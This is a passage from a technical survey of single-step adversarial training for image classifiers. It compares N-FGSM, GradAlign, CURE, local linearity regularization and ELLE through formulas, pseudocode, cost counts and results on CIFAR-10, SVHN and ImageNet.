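A smoothing argument gives at least a partial account of the mechanism. Define a smoothed loss as the average of the ordinary loss over the noise:

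$$\bar\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(x+\eta)\big]\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\frac{k^2}{6}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The gradient of the smoothed loss is the average of the gradients at the noisy points. A bump much narrower than the noise mostly cancels out of that average, so a small bump next to each training image can no longer misdirect the attack. To defeat the attack, the network would have to bend the loss over the whole region that the noise covers. The second-order approximation on the right shows that training on noisy images also penalizes upward curvature in the loss. This penalty grows with the square of the noise's half-width, so it is four times as large for noise of 2ε as for noise of ε. De Jorge and colleagues cite a related 1995 result by Chris Bishop, which links training with noise to a penalty on outputs that change too quickly.

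The argument is only approximate. Each image gets a single draw of noise per update, so the attack follows one noisy gradient and the averaging happens over many epochs. The second-order expansion is also inaccurate for wide noise and for networks whose gradients jump as units switch on and off. Still, the argument fits the finding that longer attack steps need wider noise, and it explains why adding noise differs from simply reducing the length.

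### What to set

For a new single-step run at ε = 8/255, N-FGSM with a step of ε and noise of half-width 2ε is a sensible starting point. Adapting an FGSM-RS script means widening the noise, reducing the step from 1.25ε to ε, and removing the clip that keeps the perturbation within ε of the clean image. If the clip is left in, the script will still run without complaint, but it will train on something close to random noise.

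In the nine-way comparison, which used small images and a standard perturbation budget, training with noise of half-width ε gave the same robustness as 2ε and one more point of clean accuracy. But de Jorge and colleagues found that narrow noise no longer prevented collapse at larger budgets, so 2ε is the safer choice when there is no time to compare the two.

A noise half-width of 2ε was not always enough. The ResNet-18 on SVHN at 12/255 needed 3ε, and the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 needed 4ε. For the WideResNet on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, shortening the step to 8/255 worked better than adding more noise. A trainer whose run collapses under the defaults can try more noise or a shorter step.

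Very wide noise hurts clean accuracy. With a half-width of 4ε at ε = 16/255, a pixel can move by a quarter of the full brightness range before the attack begins. The WideResNet trained this way with N-FGSM had 56.73% clean accuracy, against 64.17% for PGD-10 training. At 14/255, with the usual half-width of 2ε, the two methods were less than a point apart. The budget changed along with the noise, so the noise may not account for all of N-FGSM's 11-point loss, but PGD-10 training lost only 4.4 points over the same interval.

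Shortening the attack step is the more effective adjustment if clean accuracy matters more than the last few points of robustness. At 8/255 with default noise, a step of 6/255 gives 84.5% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy, compared with 80.6% and 48.1% at the full step. FGSM-RS has a better balance on these figures, with 84.05% clean and 46.08% robust accuracy, but it collapses at 10/255, on harder data, in wider networks and in longer runs.

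N-FGSM's noise can also be used with methods that add a penalty to the training loss. GAT, a single-step method that penalises differences in the network's outputs, ended with 1.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 when it used its own random start. With N-FGSM's noise instead and the same penalty, it reached 27.87%. At 8/255, where GAT was already stable, the change raised robust accuracy only from 50.98% to 51.8%.

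## Penalising gradients that change direction

N-FGSM keeps the loss nearly linear as a by-product of its noise. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed two years earlier, encourages this linearity directly by penalising gradients that change direction inside the perturbation budget. It made single-step training work at 16/255 without early stopping, but it takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

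### Measuring the change of direction

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\eta\sim U([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\;\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the two gradients, and FGSM uses only the gradient's direction. If that direction were the same everywhere inside the budget, every pixel's slope would keep its sign, and the loss would rise all the way to the corner that FGSM picks. Variation in how fast the loss rises would not make the attack any worse.

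The cosine is an imperfect measure of attack quality because pixels with large gradients dominate it, while FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount. The gradient could change sign at many pixels where it is small and still leave the cosine near 1. This seems to matter little in practice, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that alignment was very highly correlated with the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is a more direct test but requires running PGD.

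A second-order approximation relates alignment to curvature. Write g for the gradient at the image and H for the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient at the noisy point is then roughly g + Hη, and only the part of Hη at right angles to g changes its direction. For small noise,

$$1-\cos\;\approx\;\frac{\|(H\eta)_{\perp g}\|^2}{2\,\|g\|^2}$$

*SORA* derives this formula for PertAlign, a related measure for monitoring runs, and notes that it also applies to GradAlign. Because the formula divides by the squared gradient length, a network whose loss is steep but straight receives almost no penalty, even though it is easy to attack. Alignment therefore makes the one-step attack accurate without making the network robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the penalty without FGSM examples in the main loss, robustness did not improve significantly.

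### One training step

GradAlign adds the penalty, with a weight λ, to the FGSM loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y;\theta)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

For one batch, the steps are:

```
FGSM + GradAlign training
1  gradient:  g1 = gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x
2  attack:    δ = ε · sign(g1), then clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
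3  noise:     η = uniform random noise between −ε and ε
4  gradient:  g2 = gradient of loss(x + η, y) with respect to x
5  penalty:   P = 1 − cos(g1, g2), averaged over the batch
6  update:    move the weights against the gradient of
              loss(x + δ, y) + λ · P
```

Double backpropagation enters in line 6. Plain FGSM training also computes g1, but it uses the sign as a fixed array of numbers and discards the rest. Here the update needs to know how g1 and g2 would change if the weights changed:

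$$\nabla_\theta\cos(g_1,g_2)=\Big(\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}u_1+\Big(\frac{\partial g_2}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}u_2,\qquad u_1=\frac{1}{\|g_1\|}\Big(\frac{g_2}{\|g_2\|}-\cos(g_1,g_2)\,\frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|}\Big)$$

with u₂ the same expression after swapping g₁ and g₂. The matrix ∂g₁/∂θ has an entry for every pair of pixel value and weight, which is far too many to store. The software instead computes its product with u₁ by backpropagating through the backward pass that produced g₁. That means keeping the intermediate results of that pass in memory, and the same for g₂.

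PyTorch can backpropagate through the two gradients only if they are computed with `create_graph=True`. A script that omits this option will still run and log a plausible penalty, but the penalty will have no effect on the weights.

### Why alignment starts high

FGSM training usually works for some time before it collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's Lemma 2 gives a reason, for a network with one convolutional layer, random Gaussian weights and zero biases. Let w be a filter and z an image patch with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow, alignment is at least

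$$\max\Big\{1-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\Big[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|,\,z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\Big]^{1/2},\;0.5\Big\}$$

In a large random network, the contributions of different filters cancel, and the cosine reduces to the share of active units that stay active after the noise. A unit is active when its filter's response ⟨w, z⟩ is positive, so to switch it off the noise must contribute a negative response of at least that size. This is unlikely when ε is small compared with the patch, because the noise on different pixels mostly cancels. The cosine is at least 0.5 for any ε, because symmetric noise raises an active unit's response as often as it lowers it.

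With the filter size used on CIFAR-10, both the bound and the simulated alignment stayed between 0.7 and 1 for ε up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget. The lemma does not cover deep networks, but a ResNet-18 also started training with an alignment of 0.85. The lemma can't predict when training will destroy the alignment, because it assumes random weights, which no longer holds after the first updates.

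### How one filter destroys it

The four-filter network shows how the alignment disappears. It collapsed around epoch 6, with the same simultaneous drop in PGD accuracy and alignment as the ResNet-18. After the collapse, the Laplace-like filter and its outgoing weights grew so much larger than the others that a network with only this filter is a fair approximation. Its gradient on each patch is either zero or a multiple of the filter, so the filter cancels out of the cosine:

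$$\cos=\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\,b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2\,b_i}}$$

Here uᵢ is the outgoing weight for patch i, aᵢ is 1 if the filter is active on that patch of the clean image and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is defined the same way for the noisy image.

A Laplace filter compares a pixel with its neighbours, so it responds weakly to smooth areas and strongly to pixel noise. On clean images its response, including the bias, was mostly negative, and few patches were active. Adding uniform noise within the perturbation budget activated nearly half of the patches.

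Suppose there are 100 patches with equal weights. If 2 are active on the clean image and 50 on the noisy one, with 1 in common, the cosine is 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. An ordinary filter might be active on 50 patches in each image, with 48 in common, for a cosine of 0.96.

Removing this filter restored most of the alignment, so the filter accounts for the low value, but it is not known why training produced it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find and remove such filters in deep networks, and GradAlign is a more general substitute for doing so.

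### Results across budgets

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 16/255, and on SVHN for 15 epochs up to 12/255. Each setting had five seeds and no early stopping. The table gives average robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, measured on 1,000 test images:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
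| FGSM-RS | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| PGD-2 | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in all these settings. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10 it reached 28.88% robust accuracy, about four points below PGD-10. Comparing it with the 30.65% quoted earlier for PGD-10 would understate this gap, because that figure, like the 22.24% for FGSM-RS, comes from early-stopped runs. GradAlign's clean accuracy was 58.46%, against 60.28% for PGD-10.

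The results on SVHN are weaker. At 12/255, GradAlign scores 24.0%, not far above the 18.5% that a network would score by always predicting the most common class. Although GradAlign avoids collapse, its training with one gradient step still scores 14 points lower than PGD-10, which uses ten.

PGD-2 takes less computation than GradAlign and was more robust at 8/255 on both datasets. It needs three forward-backward pairs per batch, 1.5 times as many as FGSM. At larger budgets some of its runs collapsed, including on CIFAR-10, where the 9.9% has a standard deviation of 14 points between seeds. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 helps at these budgets too. GradAlign is therefore worth the extra computation only at budgets where two-step training has become unreliable.

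The penalty does not help where plain FGSM is already stable. On ImageNet, plain FGSM reached 30.6% at 4/255 and 20.6% at 6/255, while FGSM with GradAlign reached 30.5% and 20.3%.

The protection did prevent collapse in CIFAR-10 networks trained at 24/255 and 32/255, although clean accuracy at 32/255 was 23%, so that result is little more than a stress test. Networks trained at 8/255 for up to 200 epochs did not collapse either. Their robust accuracy fell slightly in the longer runs, which is ordinary robust overfitting.

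A method that manipulates gradients might only mask them, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.54% for GradAlign and 42.80% for FGSM-RS. Both figures were two to three points lower than under PGD-50-10, a normal difference for networks without gradient masking. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy fell further, to 20.56%. N-FGSM's AutoAttack results, from separate experiments, are within two points of these, and the method requires much less computation.

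Penalising the size of the gradient was less reliable than penalising changes in its direction. FGSM with a penalty on the squared gradient length reached 46.69% at 8/255. At 16/255 it averaged 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

### Setting the penalty weight

The weight has to grow with the budget, and the right value differs between datasets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion searched for good values at 8/255 and 16/255 only, then interpolated on a logarithmic scale. With ε in units of 1/255, their values follow

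$$\lambda_{\text{CIFAR-10}}=0.2\cdot10^{(\varepsilon-8)/8},\qquad\lambda_{\text{SVHN}}=2.5\cdot1.6^{(\varepsilon-8)/8}$$

| Budget | λ on CIFAR-10 | λ on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| 8/255 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 12/255 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| 16/255 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At 8/255, SVHN needs more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 weight. ImageNet needs a much smaller weight (0.01 at 2/255 and 4/255, and 0.1 at 6/255). With a two-step attack, smaller weights also suffice on CIFAR-10 (0.1) and SVHN (0.5).

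In a separate sweep at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with three seeds, the best penalty weight was 2. When the weight was too small, some or all runs collapsed, so robust accuracy was either zero on average or varied widely between seeds. Above 2, robust accuracy declined slowly because the penalty restricted the network more than the attack required. Any weight between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy.

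Too small a weight can ruin the whole run, while a weight twice the optimum lowers accuracy by a few points at most. On a new dataset, it therefore makes sense to start high and reduce the weight only if clean accuracy is poor. It is better to choose the weight on validation images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion selected theirs on the test sets, which makes their results slightly optimistic.

*SORA* argues that the penalty constrains the network too much, because it makes the loss more linear in random directions that an attacker would never use. The approximation above supports this, since uniform noise samples curvature equally in all directions. But the measured drop in clean accuracy relative to PGD-10 is small, at 0.9 points for 8/255 and 1.8 points for 16/255. At 8/255, FGSM-RS has 3.3 points higher clean accuracy than GradAlign but is less robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also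 tried replacing the random point with the FGSM point, which would aim the penalty at the direction of attack, and found no substantial difference.

*SORA* keeps λ at 0.2 for every dataset and network in its benchmark. This reasonably tests whether one setting transfers, but it gives little evidence of how well a tuned GradAlign could perform on a dataset that, like SVHN, needs a much larger weight.

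### Cause or symptom

Alignment and PGD accuracy fall within the same epoch, so measuring once per epoch cannot show which falls first. *SORA* reports more frequent measurements from an FGSM run on CIFAR-10. Alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, while FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged only around batch 3,825. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports slight distortion before the collapse, with the attack lowering the loss on a few images instead of raising it.

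Alignment starts to fall 50 batches before robustness is gone, but this does not prove that the fall causes the collapse. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so it may reflect the same change later. GradAlign's success is better evidence of causation because intervening on alignment prevents the collapse, though it does not explain what makes alignment fall.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for that earlier cause by changing the data. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class, with strength β:

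$$\tilde x=x+\beta\,v(y),\qquad\|v(y)\|_\infty=1$$

The pattern predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn, but an attacker with a large enough budget can disguise it. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images was stable. With the pattern added, the outcome depended on how its strength β compared with the budget ε. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the pattern and training was unaffected. When β was much larger, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. When the two were about equal, training collapsed to zero robust accuracy.

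They then tracked curvature, measured as the largest eigenvalue of H averaged over 100 training images, with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. Curvature rose steeply in both FGSM and PGD training before the collapse at about epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD but increased sharply under FGSM, finishing about 100 times higher. After the collapse, the FGSM network relied on the pattern and had largely lost its ability to classify the original images.

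They argue that the network must combine the easy pattern with harder image features to become robust, and that combining them requires a more curved loss. A multi-step attack still finds the adversarial examples in the curved region, so training corrects them. FGSM misses them, and the network can then fall back on the easy pattern. To test this, they removed every image component that overlapped with the patterns, leaving nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any strength or budget they had tried before.

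On this account, learning reduces gradient alignment, which in turn causes the attack to fail. Some loss of alignment is also normal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it decline gradually on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255 without any collapse. The account also fits the results for the GradAlign penalty, which prevented the collapse on the altered images but needed a larger weight for some pattern strengths.

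It is less certain whether natural images contain features that play the role of the added pattern. Curvature followed the same two-stage course on unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which suggests that they might. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10 images with a low-pass filter, plain FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%. This agrees with the result from the four-filter network, where a filter that amplifies fine noise caused the damage. But filtering the images did not help at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

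*ZeroGrad* (2021) instead attributes catastrophic overfitting to very small input gradients, which lead to large weight updates. FGSM takes a full step on a pixel however small its gradient, but pixels with very small gradients barely affect gradient alignment. The two explanations could therefore describe different parts of the same failure.

### Reducing the cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the threefold slowdown on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, and Niu and colleagues reported that training with GradAlign takes three to four times as long as with FGSM-RS. Each batch needs three pairs of forward and backward passes instead of two, plus a backward pass through each of the two gradient calculations. GradAlign also uses more memory, so for ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to cut the batch size from 224 to 180 in the second stage of training and from 128 to 100 in the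 third.

Several choices in the script affect the bill:

- **Reuse the attack gradient.** Plain FGSM starts from the clean image, so g1 can serve both the attack and the penalty, as in the listing. With a random start, the penalty needs a separate gradient at the clean image.
- **Process clean and noisy images together.** Computing g1 and g2 in one larger batch saves time if the graphics card has capacity to spare, but it doesn't save memory.
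- **Penalise part of the batch.** Applying the penalty to a quarter of the images would cut its extra cost to roughly a quarter, at the price of a noisier estimate.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested parallel computation and partial batches but did not test either, so anyone who uses partial batches should check that the collapse does not return. Larger reductions in computation require a penalty without double backpropagation, such as Niu and colleagues' penalty, which compares outputs, or one that estimates linearity from loss values alone.

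## Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

GradAlign uses only the direction of the gradient and needs double backpropagation. Three other penalties measure how much the loss curves. CURE (curvature regularization) compares gradients by both direction and length. Local linearity regularization searches for the perturbation at which a linear approximation of the loss is least accurate. ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) compares only loss values, which avoids double backpropagation. CURE and local linearity regularization date from 2018 and 2019, before the term "catastrophic overfitting" was in use. They were proposed as alternatives to adversarial training that need less computation, so *SORA* places curvature regularization outside fast adversarial training. ELLE, from 2024, is designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

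### CURE

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples sharply reduced the eigenvalues of H, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they then penalised curvature directly, without training on any adversarial examples.

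A second-order approximation gives a reason to expect robustness. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the network misclassifies an image. Let ‖g‖ be the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The shortest perturbation that fools the network then has a Euclidean length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when the loss is almost linear and 0.5 when ν = 4.

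The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, and a finite difference of gradients approximates each product:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)}{h}$$

Penalising curvature along each direction requires another backward pass, so CURE uses only one direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 expected for two random directions. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the network's average to 0.90.

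```
CURE fine-tuning
1  gradient:   g1 = gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x
2  direction:  z = sign(g1) / length of sign(g1)
3  gradient:   g2 = gradient of loss(x + h·z, y) with respect to x
4  penalty:    P = squared length of (g2 − g1), averaged over the batch
5  update:     move the weights against the gradient of
               loss(x, y) + λ · P
```

Line 5 needs double backpropagation, as GradAlign does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack. They took a network trained on clean images and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs, with λ = 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet-28-10. They increased the distance h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs.

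Reusing h = 1.5 requires checking the pixel scale. A step of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 0.027. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is about 6.9/255, close to the usual budget. But the paper gives its pixel range as 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would be tiny.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained with the curvature penalty reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 36.3% under PGD-20, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for adversarial training. The WideResNet reached 83.1% and 41.4%, compared with 87.3% and 45.8%. Ordinary training gave both networks 0.0% robust accuracy. PGD with 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, which uses no gradients, lowered it only to 44.5%, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Reducing curvature therefore produced most of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli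 and colleagues suggest that their second-order analysis leaves out some effects of adversarial training, or that better settings would close the gap.

### Local linearity regularization

CURE checks one fixed distance in one direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole budget for the point where the straight-line approximation fails most. The error at a perturbation δ is

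$$e(\delta)=\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

They first measured the largest error in WideResNets trained with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, the error was on the order of 10 and robust accuracy was 0.0%. With four or more, the error fell to the order of 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

The definition also gives a bound on the damage any attack can do. For every δ inside the budget,

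$$\ell(x+\delta)\le\ell(x)+|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}e(\delta')$$

Local linearity regularization (LLR) minimises these three terms, with separate weights λ and μ:

```
LLR training
1  gradient:  g1 = gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x
2  start:     δ = random point inside the budget
3  search:    repeat M times:
4                 move δ so as to increase e(δ)
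5                 clip δ back to the budget
6  penalty:   P = λ · e(δ) + μ · |δ · g1|, averaged over the batch
7  update:    move the weights against the gradient of
              loss(x, y) + P
```

The search must start at a random point because the slope of e(δ) is zero at δ = 0, so a search that began at the clean image would never move. Each search step takes one forward-backward pair, like a PGD step. The update then backpropagates through g1.

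The middle term of the bound looks indispensable, since a straight loss can still be steep. But cross-entropy is never negative, which limits how steep it can be. Write E for the largest error. The loss at x − δ is at least zero and at most ℓ(x) − δᵀg + E, so δᵀg ≤ ℓ(x) + E. Substituting this into the straight-line estimate gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)\le 2\,\ell(x)+2E$$

A network with a small clean loss and a small maximum error is therefore robust, however the attacker chooses δ. Qin and colleagues prove a different bound that supports the same conclusion. In their experiments, dropping the gradient term lowered robust accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 but by 5.7 points on ImageNet.

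At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-8 trained with LLR had 51.13% accuracy under an attack that tried every wrong class as a target, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training and 45.43% for a retrained CURE network. All three networks used the same smooth activation function. LLR used ten search steps here, so it needed no fewer passes than PGD-10.

On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained using local linearity regularisation (LLR) with two search steps took 7 hours and reached 47.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with 30 attack steps took 36 hours on the same hardware and reached 39.7%. These accuracies come from 1,000 test images, and part of the fivefold speed-up comes from the baseline's unusually long attack. At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps, and its clean accuracy was 13 points below that of adversarial training. Both methods had robust accuracy of around 6%.

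LLR still suffers catastrophic overfitting when its search is shortened to one step. On CIFAR-10, without the gradient term, one search step gave 93.03% clean and 1.60% robust accuracy, whereas two steps gave 90.46% and 44.50%. The bound depends on the true maximum error, which one step evidently underestimates. Two steps are enough for LLR to work, although two-step PGD training had collapsed to 0.00%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used a penalty based on the same kind of error specifically to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and combined it with a scaled attack step.

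### ELLE

A function is linear on a region exactly when its value at any point between two others equals the interpolated value. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, turn this test into a penalty. For two random points xₐ and x_b inside the budget, a random weight t between 0 and 1, and the point x_c = (1 − t)xₐ + t x_b, they penalise

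$$E_{\text{lin}}=\Big(\ell(x_c)-(1-t)\,\ell(x_a)-t\,\ell(x_b)\Big)^2$$

A Taylor expansion around x_c connects it to curvature:

$$\ell(x_c)-(1-t)\,\ell(x_a)-t\,\ell(x_b)\approx-\frac{t(1-t)}{2}\,(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b)$$

ELLE penalises the same second derivatives as CURE, but computes no gradient with respect to the image beyond the one the FGSM attack needs.

```
ELLE training (lines marked A belong only to ELLE-A)
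1    attack:   δ = ε · sign(gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x)
2    points:   xa, xb = x + separate uniform noise between −ε and ε
3              t = uniform random number between 0 and 1
4              xc = (1 − t) · xa + t · xb
5    penalty:  E = (loss(xc) − (1 − t) · loss(xa) − t · loss(xb))²
6 A  weight:   if E > mean + 2 standard deviations of earlier values:
7 A                λ = λmax
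8 A            otherwise:  λ = 0.99 · λ
9 A            add E to the list of earlier values
10   update:   move the weights against the gradient of
               loss(x + δ, y) + λ · E
```

A script should square each image's error before averaging over the batch, because averaging first would let upward and downward bends in different images cancel.

The adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ = 0, sets it to its maximum when the error is unusually large, and then halves it about every 69 batches unless another large error occurs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had noticed that during the first 15 epochs, before FGSM training collapses, ELLE kept the error ten times lower than FGSM did, which suggested that a constant penalty restricts the network for no benefit. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reached a compatible conclusion using a simple network,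 finding that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adaptive schedule raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.78% to 44.32%.

The adaptive rule depends on the error rising early enough. In the FGSM run that *SORA* tracked batch by batch, ELLE's error changed later than gradient alignment did. ELLE-A collapsed in some settings when its maximum weight was low (1,000 on CIFAR-10 or 5,000 on SVHN).

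### Time and memory

The next table counts the work per training image. Extra images are those beyond the clean and attacked ones.

| Method | Gradients with respect to the image | Gradients differentiated again | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CURE | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LLR, M search steps | M + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ELLE | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured training times for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 with one A100 graphics card: 5.06 minutes for FGSM, 6.29 for ELLE and 15.89 for GradAlign. ELLE's overhead of 24% is surprisingly small, given that it needs five forward-backward pairs (one for the attack and four for the weight update) and FGSM needs two. Spare capacity on the card could explain the low overhead for a ResNet-18, but it is a less convincing explanation for the much larger WideResNet-28-10, where they also found similar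 times per step. Anyone training a large network should therefore time a few hundred batches before relying on the 24% figure.

ELLE's main stated limitation is memory, because it needs three extra images. That comparison is based on the number of images rather than measured memory use, and GradAlign's double backpropagation also takes extra memory. The ELLE-2p variant replaces x_b with the FGSM image, so it needs one fewer image.

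Approximating GradAlign's gradients from loss values would have been impractical, because ordinary finite differences would take 6,146 extra loss evaluations for each CIFAR-10 image.

### One example for four measures

Take a loss of two pixels, ℓ = x₁ + ½c·x₂². Its gradient is (1, c·x₂), so the slope along the first pixel never changes, and c sets the curvature along the second. With c = 1, compare the origin with the point (0, 1):

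- The gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine is 1/√2 = 0.71, the quantity GradAlign uses.
- Their squared difference is 1, the quantity in CURE.
- The straight line from the origin predicts a loss of 0 at (0, 1), where the actual loss is 0.5. The error in LLR is therefore 0.5.
- Halfway between the points the loss is 0.125, while interpolation gives 0.25. The midpoint error is 0.125, which ELLE then squares.

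For general c, the four values are 1/√(1 + c²), c², c/2 and c/8. Other losses separate the measures:

| Loss | Second point | Gradient cosine | Squared gradient difference | Straight-line error | Midpoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + ½x₂² | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10x₁ + ½x₂² | (0, 1) | 0.995 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| x₁ + ½x₁² | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1x₁ + 0.05x₂² | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
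| x₁ + ½x₁² − ½x₂² | (1, 1) | 0.89 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Curvature that leaves the gradient's direction unchanged does not affect the cosine (third row), and curvature that is small relative to a steep slope barely affects it (second row). Neither kind of curvature weakens an FGSM attack much.

The squared gradient difference depends on the scale of the loss. In the fourth row, the loss is the first row's divided by ten. Its shape is the same, but the squared gradient difference is a hundred times smaller. A network can therefore lower CURE's penalty by becoming less confident overall. The straight-line and midpoint errors have the same weakness.

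CURE also misses curvature outside its chosen direction. In the first row, the gradient at the origin is (1, 0), so CURE would compare it with the gradient at a point further along x₁ and find no difference. FGSM with a budget of 1 moves in the same direction and reaches a loss of 1, although the loss at the corner (1, 1) is 1.5.

In the last row, the loss curves upward along one pixel and downward along the other, and the two effects cancel on the diagonal, so both measures based on loss values equal zero. ELLE draws new points for every batch, which makes such cancellation unlikely to last, and LLR can move its search to another point.

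A low value does not always mean that training succeeded, either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network with GradAlign at a perturbation size of 26/255 and a regularization weight of 8, and it gave every image the same label. ELLE's error fell to zero, as expected for a constant function. GradAlign's penalty rose to the value it takes when gradients point in unrelated directions, because the direction of a vanishing gradient is mostly noise.

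### Results against the other linearity penalties

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each penalty for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, using three seeds. In the table, each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR, random point | 75.0 / 42.2 | 42.8 / 16.9 |
| CURE | 77.7 / 43.6 | 52.5 / 18.3 |
| GradAlign | 80.5 / 44.7 | 44.4 / 17.5 |
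| ELLE | 80.1 / 42.8 | 59.7 / 18.3 |
| ELLE-A | 79.8 / 44.3 | 59.2 / 18.0 |
| PGD-10 | 79.1 / 47.0 | 59.6 / 24.8 |

The LLR row says little about the method of Qin and colleagues, because it replaces their search with one random perturbation to save time.

ELLE's advantage over GradAlign at 16/255 is also doubtful. GradAlign's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds in this experiment, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign runs at this budget scored about 14 points higher on clean images and three points higher under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the two sets of GradAlign results agree. ELLE needs much less compute than GradAlign and is about as robust.

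N-FGSM adds no passes and still outperformed both versions of ELLE in the same experiments, reaching 44.81% at 8/255 and 20.59% at 16/255.

### Large budgets and long runs

ELLE's case is stronger where N-FGSM fails. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested budgets up to 26/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 12/255 on SVHN, and also combined ELLE-A with N-FGSM's noise. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy after the short schedule:

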